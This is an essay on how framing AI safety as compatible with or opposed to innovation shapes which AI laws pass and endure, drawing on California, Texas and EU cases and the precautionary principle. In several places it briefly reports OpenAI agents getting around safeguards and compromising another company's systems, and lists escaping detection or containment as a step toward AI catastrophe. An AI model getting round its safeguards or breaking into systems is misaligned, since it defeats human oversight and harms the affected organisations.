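# How the innovation versus safety framing shapes which AI risk policies survive

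## The two frames and what it means for an AI rule to survive

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence, from biased hiring software to models that could help someone build a weapon. Critics of many proposals object that safety rules will slow innovation. Some supporters of regulation accept this tradeoff, and others deny that it exists. Their choice between these positions may affect which rules pass and how much of those rules remains a few years later. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build.

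On 11 September 2025, the California Assembly's privacy committee heard both sides of the argument over SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of frontier models. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the vice chair, Assemblymember Diane Dixon, asked, "how do we know that we will not stifle innovation?" Wiener answered that innovation and public safety are "not mutually exclusive". He argued that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the public reaction could stifle innovation. He also called the bill "very light touch". It dealt mainly with transparency, let companies redact trade secrets, and set up CalCompute, a plan for public computing power that small innovators could use. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September.

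Wiener's two reasons support different laws. The fear of a backlash would justify a strict rule as readily as a mild one, if the rule made a disaster less likely, so a legislator who accepted that reason could vote for mandatory outside audits. The "light touch" argument works only for a bill that requires little of developers, and a legislator persuaded by it would have reason to oppose any amendment that required more.

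### The frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces a passage in which the communication scholar Robert Entman describes framing as making selected parts of a situation prominent to promote a certain definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgment or remedy. A frame need not be false, since two people can agree on every fact about a bill and still disagree over which facts deserve attention.

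In a trade-off frame, speakers on both sides assume that more safety means less innovation. US Vice President JD Vance took the side of innovation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, telling delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the geopolitical form of this view the "Regulation Sacrifice," the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

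People who would choose safety over innovation can use the trade-off frame too. On 4 September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener and the lawmakers behind New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws asked the leading companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outside parties verifying that they did. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Wiener's office, presents the request as a response to OpenAI agents that had got around safeguards and compromised another company's systems. The signatories were asking for slower progress in exchange for safety, a year after Wiener had told Dixon that California could have both.

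People who warn that looser AI rules are dangerous don't necessarily see safety and innovation as a trade-off, since they may also think stricter rules wouldn't hold innovators back. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes mainstream accounts of AI policy as largely zero-sum. One of its examples is Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who said that a European Commission plan to amend EU digital law would "let loose unsafe AI systems". The example fits poorly because Hickok doesn't say in that quote that safety rules hold back innovation.

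That last belief is the basis of the compatibility frame, in which safety rules leave innovation unharmed or help it. The law professor Anu Bradford makes the more cautious case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that US technology companies succeeded because of deeper features of the American legal and technological system, which the EU has not managed to copy. If so, light regulation did not produce that success, and Europe could keep its rules and still catch up by reforming other things. Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules speed innovation up because clear duties reduce uncertainty and investment flows towards regulated markets. But a review of environmental law by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could induce innovation in cleaner technologies.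 Small effects fit Bradford's position better than a claim that rules usually benefit firms enough to cover the cost of compliance.

Speakers often mix the frames. Wiener told Dixon that no choice was necessary, but minutes later, when she pressed him on why smaller developers would face lighter duties, he used trade-off language, saying that a legislator is "always striking a balance". Speakers can also use the same phrase to make different claims. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Wiener that month praised the AI company Anthropic for showing that responsible practices and product performance "aren't mutually exclusive". This claim is about what one company chose to do, and it leaves open how much a law would burden a company that had chosen otherwise.

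### Which innovation?

Whether Wiener's answer to Dixon conflicts with his later call for pacing depends partly on what innovation means. Statisticians use a fairly strict definition. The *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from what the firm had before and that the firm has put on the market or into use, which excludes ideas and prototypes. The manual also counts diffusion, so a hospital that adopts software long familiar elsewhere is innovating.

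In arguments over AI rules, "innovation" has at least four meanings: how fast developers produce more capable frontier models, the number of start-ups, the amount of investment, and the useful products that reach people. A rule can harm one and help another. A duty to test the largest models before release could delay the frontier without affecting start-ups. A paperwork duty that applied equally to everyone might barely affect a giant company but put a small one out of business. SB 53 clearly distinguishes frontier speed from start-up numbers. It puts its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more whose models take over 10²⁶ computing operations to train, while CalCompute is meant to help companies and researchers who cannot afford computing power.

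Politicians tend to choose the metrics that suit them. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California said that the law would "boost innovation and protect public safety". As evidence of the state's strength, the office cited that California had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and 15.7% of US job postings in AI, and that the Bay Area received more than half of global venture funding for AI start-ups. These figures describe the state before the law took effect, and they do not measure how fast models improve or whether ordinary people gain from them.

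How successful the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, looks depends on whether it is judged by new products or by privacy. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law had driven out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones, and they estimated that the benefit to consumers fell by about a third. The same apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the research bureau that issued the study. The law therefore delivered some of the privacy it promised. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study probably overestimated the exits because it had no control condition, meaning no comparable set of apps that the law left alone.

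### Survival

An AI rule can fail at any of five stages: proposal, vote, signature, entry into force and later revision. The first version of a broad Texas bill never got out of committee. Wiener's earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's governor signed a comprehensive AI law, but the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), before most companies had to comply. Survival covers both how far a rule gets through these stages and how much of its content remains.

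Measuring content means comparing successive texts provision by provision. Five labels cover what can happen to a provision:

- **Kept:** the duty is the same in substance, even if the wording differs.
- **Weakened:** the duty remains but covers fewer companies or situations, demands less, or carries a smaller penalty.
- **Dropped:** the later text has no such duty.
- **Postponed:** the duty remains but starts later.
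- **Added:** the later text contains a duty that the earlier one lacked.

A provision can earn two labels at once, for instance when legislators delay a duty and also narrow it.

For example, in December 2024 Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709, which would have put extensive duties on companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* recounts that when the bill died in committee, he filed a much milder version, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025. The table draws on the comparison in K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025).

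| Provision | Original bill (HB 1709) | Signed law (HB 149) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private employers tell applicants and staff that they use AI | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Employers assess their systems for bias | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Companies adopt a policy for managing AI risk | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Ban on unlawful discrimination through AI | Not limited to intent | Covers only intentional discrimination | Weakened |
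| "Sandbox" in which companies test AI while the state suspends some rules | Included | Included | Kept |

Texas's AI bill became law and took effect in January 2026, but not all of its content survived. Private companies were spared the most demanding duties, while the provision designed to encourage innovation remained intact. The law still lets the state attorney general demand information about an AI system after a single complaint, according to *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025). A company then has 60 days to fix a violation. Ferraro and Saber expect the state to review many businesses and punish few.

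The labels require judgment. HB 149 still makes state agencies and health care providers disclose their use of AI, so a researcher who treated disclosure as a single duty would mark it "weakened" where the table has "dropped". The labels also don't measure importance. Viviane Gravey and Andrew Jordan faced the same problem in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (2016), when they coded 47 reforms of 19 EU environmental laws that politicians had targeted for cuts. They marked each change as an expansion, a cut or no change, and gave every change the same value. Cuts were the least common outcome, even after open calls for them. A single reform could also combine different kinds of change. The 2006 revision of the Bathing Water Directive removed 26 instruments, such as limits on particular pollutants, added 10 and kept only six. Counting the changes doesn't show whether the 10 additions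 made up for the 26 removals. The same holds for AI law, where losing an audit requirement may matter more than keeping five definitions.

### The feasible set

Whether a rule survives depends on who has to agree to it. In California that means committees, two chambers and a governor, and then any later majority that might want to amend the law. The feasible set is the range of rules that could win the agreement they need and then keep it. Gravey and Jordan note that where many actors hold a veto, cutting an existing policy is also hard, so a modest rule that passes may last.

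Some rules drop out of consideration long before a vote. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that the reports treated AI as both unavoidable and revolutionary, gave industry voices disproportionate weight, and largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption. A record of votes and vetoes will miss any effect a frame has at this earlier stage, although an option's absence from committee reports does not prove that it could never have passed.

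The compatibility frame could widen the feasible set by helping some rules pass that would otherwise have failed, but it could also block rules that would otherwise have passed, for example by leading legislators to expect that a good safety rule costs developers almost nothing. Because it could do both, helping several transparency laws pass while making one audit law impossible, the number of AI laws on the books can't show whether the frame widens or narrows the set.

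Both effects depend on what would have happened under another frame, which nobody can observe directly. In California, Senator Scott Wiener argued for SB 1047 in 2024 in nearly the words he later used for SB 53. "Innovation and safety can go hand in hand," he said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and he also called that bill "light touch." Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which had the same author and frame, so the frame alone was not enough to win a signature. But SB 53 was also milder, and it followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Without the compatibility frame, SB 53 might have failed, or it might have passed with more of its original duties.

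Concessions may also lead to the framing, rather than the reverse. A sponsor who has already cut a bill to satisfy its opponents can more plausibly say that it will not hurt innovation. The public record seldom shows which came first. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff why SB 53 had changed in its last weeks and who had worked on the individual edits, a spokesperson replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

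Researchers can get closer to the missing comparison in two ways. They can show randomly chosen groups the same rule under different frames, which isolates the frame's effect on opinion, but the participants are not passing a law. They can also compare successive texts of real laws, but the frame changes along with lobbying, elections and the content of the bill. Without a comparable case in which legislators heard a different argument, this second method has the same gap that the Oxford critics found in the GDPR study. It can show what disappeared after an event, but not that the event was the cause.

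## Why a compatibility frame could widen or narrow the range of rules

### How a frame changes an opinion

People usually have several considerations in mind when they judge a proposal. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe the resulting opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + …

Each *v* is a person's judgment of how well the proposal does on one consideration, such as safety or economic growth. Each *w* is how much that consideration matters to the person at that moment. Ordinary persuasion changes a *v*, as when a legislator reads a study and decides that outside audits of AI companies cost less than she thought. A frame changes a *w*, so she can keep all her beliefs about audits and still switch from opposing to supporting them, because safety now matters more to her than growth.

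The compatibility frame can both widen and narrow the range of rules that survive. If legislators believe the claim that "this bill won't slow anyone down," a rule that would slow development has a better chance of passing. But the claim also brings up innovation, which gives a legislator who had been thinking only about accidents a second thing to consider. A sponsor who mentions innovation in order to dismiss the worry may give it more weight than it had before, which hurts the rule's chances.

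Legislators also hear opposing frames. In Chong and Druckman's account, a strong frame, one that listeners find persuasive, tends to beat a weak one even when people hear the weak one more often. Two strong frames that oppose each other tend to cancel out and leave people closer to the values they started with. Abiri criticises one strong rival to the compatibility frame, an argument that ties speed to national security and so makes any delay look dangerous.

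Chong studied frames that answer earlier frames and found that a reply always works on people whose first opinion was weak, and that repeating it can strengthen the effect. People with a strong first opinion are harder to persuade, though a reply has more effect after a delay, when that opinion has had time to fade. Tactics that succeed with the first group may backfire with the second. A legislator who has worked on a bill for months probably belongs to the second group, while most voters have barely heard of the bill, so a slogan that works in an advertisement could easily fail in a committee room.

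### Whose consent a rule needs

A frame can change millions of opinions without changing a law, because a change in policy requires the agreement of particular people and bodies, whom the political scientist George Tsebelis calls "veto players." Within a legislature, the pivotal member is the one whose vote turns a losing bill into a winning one. A frame may get a bill passed by moving this member slightly, but not by making the bill's firm supporters more enthusiastic. The pivotal person changes from stage to stage, and at the final stage of SB 1047 it was Newsom.

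Public opinion can reach policymakers, but perhaps only in part. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress, to test whether a rise in public discussion predicted a later rise in Congress's. It did for discussion of AI in general and of its economic promise, but not for discussion of its ethical and social risks. This might suggest that a safety rule gets more attention from legislators when its supporters describe it in economic terms.

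The evidence for that is thin. Only 413 of the messages from Congress over three years used the ethical frame, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It also measures attention rather than votes, and Schiff warns against treating the results as firm proof of causation. The data end before any state passed a law on frontier models.

### How the set could widen

A compatibility frame could widen the range of rules by convincing legislators that a rule won't slow companies down. A legislator who opposed the rule only for that reason would then have no objection, even if her view of AI's dangers hadn't changed. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) deny that safer AI development has to be slower. They propose "win-win" measures: stronger regulatory institutions, flexible legal powers, and access to the information that regulators would need in an emergency. They expect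 these measures to burden AI companies only negligibly, because taxpayers would pay for them.

A rule that seems to have few drawbacks can attract people who agree on little else. Winter and Bullock give the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects the US government to take over the most advanced AI work, and Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer who wants to prevent that kind of centralisation. Winter and Bullock argue that a better-prepared government would be useful in either future. They also ask people who want much stricter rules to in the meantime support measures to prepare the government, saying these are more politically realistic.

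Some companies may then join the coalition. A sponsor of New York's frontier AI law argues in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies know good safety practice better than regulators do but will race to the bottom without enforcement. If so, a company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one, and it gains some protection from rivals that would skip the work. OpenAI has even proposed a federal framework that would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

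However, companies don't always need the compatibility frame to support safety. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes this as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost", which is a trade-off frame. Endorsing a slower pace is easier, though, than accepting a law that enforces one.

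The last step is the fear of a backlash, which Wiener raised with Dixon. Winter and Bullock similarly worry that an unprepared government could eventually impose "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation". A mild rule now could help prevent that. It may also make a stricter rule possible later, because recruiting experts and arranging secure testing takes years, and a government that already has both could write an audit law that works. The compatibility frame would then slowly widen the range of feasible policies, through rules that look unimportant when they pass.

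### How the set could narrow

The same speech also supports the argument that the frame narrows the range of rules. Suppose supporters defend a rule on safety plans by saying that it does not harm innovation. Opponents can then ask whether the next rule does. Supporters have already conceded that this is a fair question, so each rule must pass the test of not harming innovation.

*Radical Optionality* shows how this can happen even among people who take catastrophe seriously. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on preparation, but the only downside they treat as needing much caution is harm to innovation. By that standard, an expensive government testing institute is easy to accept, while a short delay before a model's release would need justification. They accept that stronger regulation could become necessary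 if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but legislators would have to recognise this early enough to act.

A test of this kind also moves the burden of proof. A company that dislikes a bill ordinarily has to persuade legislators that the bill will do damage, but under the test the regulator has to show that a rule will do none, usually before anyone has tried it. The EU's innovation principle is a formal version of the test, which calls for officials to assess and address effects on innovation whenever they consider new legislation. A single pivotal legislator can apply the test informally by repeatedly asking whether a rule would harm innovation.

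Sponsors can anticipate this and leave out the strictest provisions before they introduce a bill. If enough of them do so, strict rules look unrealistic partly because nobody is proposing them. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty banning frontier AI development, or a moratorium on building data centres, had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon. By mid-September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The forecast was about passage, so the bill doesn't refute it, but it shows that a strict proposal can reach the agenda quickly. It did so with little help from the compatibility frame, since pausing development openly means slower progress.

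The compatibility frame can also limit rules if it succeeds. OpenAI's framework would adopt the three state laws and then preempt the states, meaning that federal law would stop them from making their own rules. The frame might then help a modest duty spread from three states to fifty while preventing any of them from adding audits. Whether the country ends up with more regulation or less depends on what the states would otherwise have done.

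### The view that frames only decorate

Both arguments assume that framing affects what politicians decide. A sceptic could reply that interests decide the outcome and politicians choose a frame to fit it. On this view, a governor who wants technology companies to stay but fears blame for a disaster will sign a mild bill and veto a strict one, whatever the sponsor says about innovation. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signing of SB 53 fit this account well. Schiff reports a similar suspicion that officials may praise public consultation to avoid more extensive action.

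But legislators often don't know where their interests lie. Nobody can predict with much confidence how many jobs California would lose under an audit law, or how many votes a governor would lose after an accident, so a frame could affect the guess. The hypothesis that framing has no effect is most plausible for actors with large, clear stakes, such as a company facing a rule that would delay its next model, and less plausible for an undecided legislator with no AI companies in her district. Lobbyists supply both pressure and frames, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate.

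### An invented example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how a compatibility frame could widen or narrow the range of rules that one pivotal legislator accepts. She scores each of four rules for safety benefit and for harm to innovation, and she accepts a rule if its benefit score is at least 1.5 times its harm score.

| Rule | Benefit | Cost | Benefit ÷ cost | No frame | Perceived cost cut by 30% | No rule may cost more than 1.5 | Both effects |
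|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Incident reports | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Outside audits | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Licensing | 8 | 9 | 0.9 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Rules that pass** | | | | **2** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

In the widening case, the frame makes every cost look 30% smaller. The cost of audits falls from 5 to 3.5, their ratio rises to about 1.7, and they pass. Licensing still fails, with a ratio of about 1.3. The arithmetic is the same whether she now thinks audits cost less or cares less about their cost.

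In the narrowing case, she sees the same costs as before but refuses any rule that costs more than 1.5. Her original standard let a large enough benefit justify any cost, but with this cap, the benefit of a rule that exceeds it no longer matters. Licensing would fail even if its benefit were 80. Incident reports, which she would have accepted without the frame, now fail too.

When both effects operate, the perceived cost of incident reports falls to 1.4, just under the cap, while audits remain far above it at 3.5. The same two rules pass as with no frame. A researcher who compared the laws might therefore conclude that the frame did nothing, although it changed both the perceived costs and the standard used to judge the rules.

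The results depend on the size of each effect. Audits pass once the frame cuts perceived cost by 20%, but licensing passes only with a cut of about 41%. With the cap in place, incident reports survive only if the cut is at least 25%, and audits only if it is at least 70%. The number of rules is also a poor measure of their total benefit. If benefits simply add up, the one extra rule that passes with the 30% cut raises the total from 7 to 13.

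The example leaves out bargaining. A real legislator could ask the sponsor to exempt small companies from audits, which would lower both scores, or trade her vote for something unrelated. The example also fixes the list of rules in advance, so it can't account for sponsors who never propose licensing because they expect it to fail.

### Two positions from autumn 2026

Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation four days after the labs endorsed a slower pace, argues for combining safety with continued progress. Castro was responding in particular to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Castro says this number has no empirical basis, because there is no record of such events and no model that converts today's capabilities into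 a probability of extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and then overcome every remaining physical and institutional barrier.

He treats fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation and agents that find ways around restrictions as real dangers, and he calls for investment in security, testing, monitoring and accountability. He opposes a slowdown mainly because, although it would limit some risks, it would also hold back more capable AI that could improve safety by helping researchers find software flaws, test safeguards and study how models work.

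The usual compatibility argument, made by Bradford and by Winter and Bullock, is that certain safety rules won't harm innovation. Castro argues instead that innovation can produce safety, which gives a legislator a reason to fund research but no particular reason to impose a duty on developers. He still leaves room for some duties, since ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) reports that he favoured incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems over a ban. He therefore doesn't apply a cap as strict as the one in the invented example, though industry may accept an audit of a hiring system much more easily than an audit that could delay a frontier model.

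Castro's point about numbers doesn't settle how much caution is reasonable. If nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, nobody can show that it is negligible, and his comparisons with "grey goo" and black holes at the Large Hadron Collider draw on fears that came to nothing. He also says that researchers have demonstrated parts of the dangerous chain in controlled settings, but by then one part had happened outside them, when the OpenAI agents that prompted Wiener's call for pacing compromised another company's system. The disagreement is about who must supply the evidence, and Castro's position on that has been consistent. In a report he co-wrote (ITIF, 2019), he objected that some AI policies concentrated on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and would slow adoption.

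Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as slow organisations, regulation and professional norms. They describe people who take only AI's power seriously as technological determinists. They say this group includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing capabilities. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously tend to defend existing institutions and limit the adoption of AI. The researchers themselves take both seriously.

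One example is medicine. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree about the trials but want to ask next how to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it in computer simulations. This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society but were nothing like a separate species.

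They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad range of defences. Alignment, the work of making models pursue intended goals, is only one of these. They put most emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected. They grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time" but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

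Kapoor and his co-authors mostly change which rules are under discussion, and don't promise that safety rules will place no burden on developers. A legislator who follows their approach would consider reforms to hospitals, courts and regulators, where the same measure might spread a useful technology and reduce its harms. This could widen the range of feasible rules by adding measures that AI companies have little reason to oppose. It could also narrow the range if legislators treated resilience as a substitute for duties on developers, although a portfolio that still includes alignment doesn't require that.

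### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ most over costly rules such as audits and licensing. All three are consistent with the passage of cheap transparency laws.

| | Polls | Randomised experiments | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Widening** | People who see safety and innovation as compatible support costly rules as well as cheap ones | The compatibility frame raises support for costly rules, including among legislators | Cheap duties survive, and later laws add costlier ones |
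| **Narrowing** | People who see them as compatible support cheap rules but turn against costly ones | The frame raises support for cheap rules and lowers it for costly ones, or makes people demand proof of no harm | Costly duties disappear first, and harmlessness to innovation becomes a condition for new rules |
| **No effect** | Opinion may vary with wording, but laws don't follow it | The frame does little to people with clear stakes, or its effect vanishes once opponents reply | Content changes when the balance of power or interests changes, whatever frame the sponsor uses |

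Polls are the weakest of these tests. People who already favour regulation may call it compatible with innovation for that reason, and a poll of the public is weak evidence about a pivotal legislator. Experiments avoid the first problem, but to separate widening from narrowing, researchers have to ask about cheap and costly rules separately, since an average across all rules could hide opposite effects. They should also ask how much participants think each rule would cost. In the invented example, the answers would reveal an effect even when the same two rules pass.

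Legal texts record what the people with power accepted, but the narrowing and no-effect hypotheses both predict that the costliest duties will be removed first. Companies lobby hardest against the duties that cost them most, so a bill could lose its audits even if nobody mentioned innovation. Where the record shows the order of events, it can help distinguish the two hypotheses. If the sponsor uses the frame first and legislators then cite it as their reason for removing the audits, that supports the narrowing hypothesis, though the legislators may have had other, unstated reasons.

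## The case against the precautionary principle and the replies

The precautionary principle lets regulators act against a serious possible harm before the science is settled. It gives more of the benefit of the doubt to the people a technology might hurt, while a legislator who makes supporters prove that a rule won't harm innovation gives it to developers. Laws on frontier models mostly deal with harms that haven't happened yet, so a successful argument against all precaution would weaken the case for even the mild laws.

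### Weak and strong versions

According to *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament's research service, West German lawmakers developed the principle in the 1970s while preparing legislation on air pollution. European governments wrote it into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 without defining it. That same year, governments at the Rio Earth Summit adopted the best-known weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version does not specify which measures to take.

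In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on a strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, left out any mention of cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth gave US senators an even stricter version, under which an activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage won't occur. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) points out that, taken literally, this demands 100% certainty, which is more than a criminal court needs to convict.

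Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in the tool they call for. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, describes versions ranging from merely allowing regulation under uncertainty to prohibiting an activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Another version only requires people who expose others to a possible risk to disclose what they know about it. California's SB 53 is much closer to this disclosure version than to a prohibition. A licensing system that approved only models already proven safe would be a prohibition.

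### The European Commission's conditions

EU officials work from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Before invoking the principle, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect, evaluate the available science, and find that it can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure they then take should meet six conditions:

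- It is proportional to the chosen level of protection and doesn't aim at zero risk.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete.
- It rests on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review it as the science develops.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

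A total ban may be the only possible response in some cases but disproportionate in others. Officials can also fund research, warn the public, or decide to do nothing. The comparison of costs and benefits should include an economic analysis where feasible, although the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

The Commission doesn't reverse the burden of proof as a general rule. According to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, officials can require the producer to prove safety only on a case-by-case basis.

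### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's main argument starts from a strong version of the precautionary principle, in which regulators must act against any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates plausible risks too. If a country bans nuclear power, its utilities may burn more coal. If it bans asbestos, manufacturers may turn to substitutes that also cause cancer. The principle therefore forbids both the technology and the ban, and gives no guidance on which to choose. Sunstein argues that people think it does only because they ignore some of the risks.

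Sunstein's argument is good against the version of the precautionary principle he describes, but laws rarely use that version. He calls the weak versions "unobjectionable and important", and he describes the Commission's approach as "entirely sensible" if it means attending to significant risks when the cost of control isn't excessive. But he objects to putting health ahead of economics, since a tiny health gain wouldn't justify an enormous expense, and large expenses can damage people's health.

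Still, the rules on medicines show that legislators sometimes adopt a strong version of the principle for particular products. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it as a rule that puts the burden of proving safety on firms, which must therefore research the risks of what they sell. Such a rule doesn't paralyse regulators, because they withhold approval until the evidence arrives. But it gives the risks of a new product priority over the risks of delay, and supporters need a separate reason for that. The standard of proof also matters, because a company can finish a required set of tests but may never be able to prove that its product poses no risk.

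### Benefits forgone and the two errors

Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines, but other patients may die waiting for a medicine that works. Sunstein uses this "drug lag" to show that precaution can cost lives as well as money. The Commission's conditions already require officials to count such losses, so the example is an objection to regulators who ignore them, not to the weak principle.

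Governments have also acted too late. According to Bourguignon, scientists suggested in 1974 that halocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone layer. Some countries began restricting them in 1977, but the international agreement to phase them out came only in 1987.

A regulator can therefore err by allowing a harmful technology or by blocking a safe one. The table uses invented costs and assumes a 10% chance that the technology is harmful. The expected cost of allowing it is 10% of the cost of allowing a harmful technology, and the expected cost of blocking it is 90% of the cost of blocking a safe one.

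| Option and type of harm | Cost of allowing a harmful technology | Cost of blocking a safe one | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, reversible harm | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Allow |
| Ban, irreversible harm | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | Ban |
| Ban, irreversible harm but large benefits | 100 | 50 | 10 | 45 | Allow |
| Short delay for tests, same technology as above | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | Delay |

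Irreversible harm does more damage because nobody can correct the mistake later. In the first row, where harm is reversible, a ban is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 17%. That threshold falls to about 1% in the second row, where harm is irreversible. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify a ban, since a ban in the third row would give up benefits larger than the expected harm it prevents. A short delay for the same technology is worthwhile. The last row assumes that the tests catch every harmful technology, but the delay would still be worthwhile if they caught only a fifth.

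Kaivanto reaches a similar result with a more general model. If regulators have no evidence that separates harmful technologies from safe ones, they should switch from allowing to blocking where the two expected losses are equal, as in the table. If they have some such evidence, waiting and monitoring is best across a middle range. Kaivanto argues that a regulatory sandbox can keep a technology in that range by limiting the scale and length of a trial. This works only if the harm stays inside the sandbox, which may be hard to guarantee for the most capable models, as the OpenAI agents' break-in at another company shows.

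A more basic objection is that nobody may know the costs and benefits. RECIPES, an EU-funded research project on precaution and innovation, raises it in its guidance for EU policymakers, *Precaution for responsible innovation* (2022). The guidance recommends against relying much on cost-benefit analysis where the costs and benefits are both fundamentally unknown, and asks officials to decide openly whose interests get the benefit of the doubt. That is more honest than inventing a probability, but it leaves open whom officials should favour. They would still have to judge whether a mistake could be reversed and how much would be lost by delaying.

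### The bias towards visible harms

Sunstein also argues that precaution appeals to people because of predictable errors in how they think about risk. They worry about air travel more than heat waves because plane crashes come to mind more easily. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. A regulator with these habits will notice patients injured by a new drug and overlook patients who never received a drug that would have helped them.

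The bias can also favour a new technology. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, argues that free-market critics of precaution often give too much weight to tangible effects. A product's sales and jobs are visible now, but an accident that might happen in ten years is not. This could help explain why governments took decades to remove lead from petrol despite early warnings.

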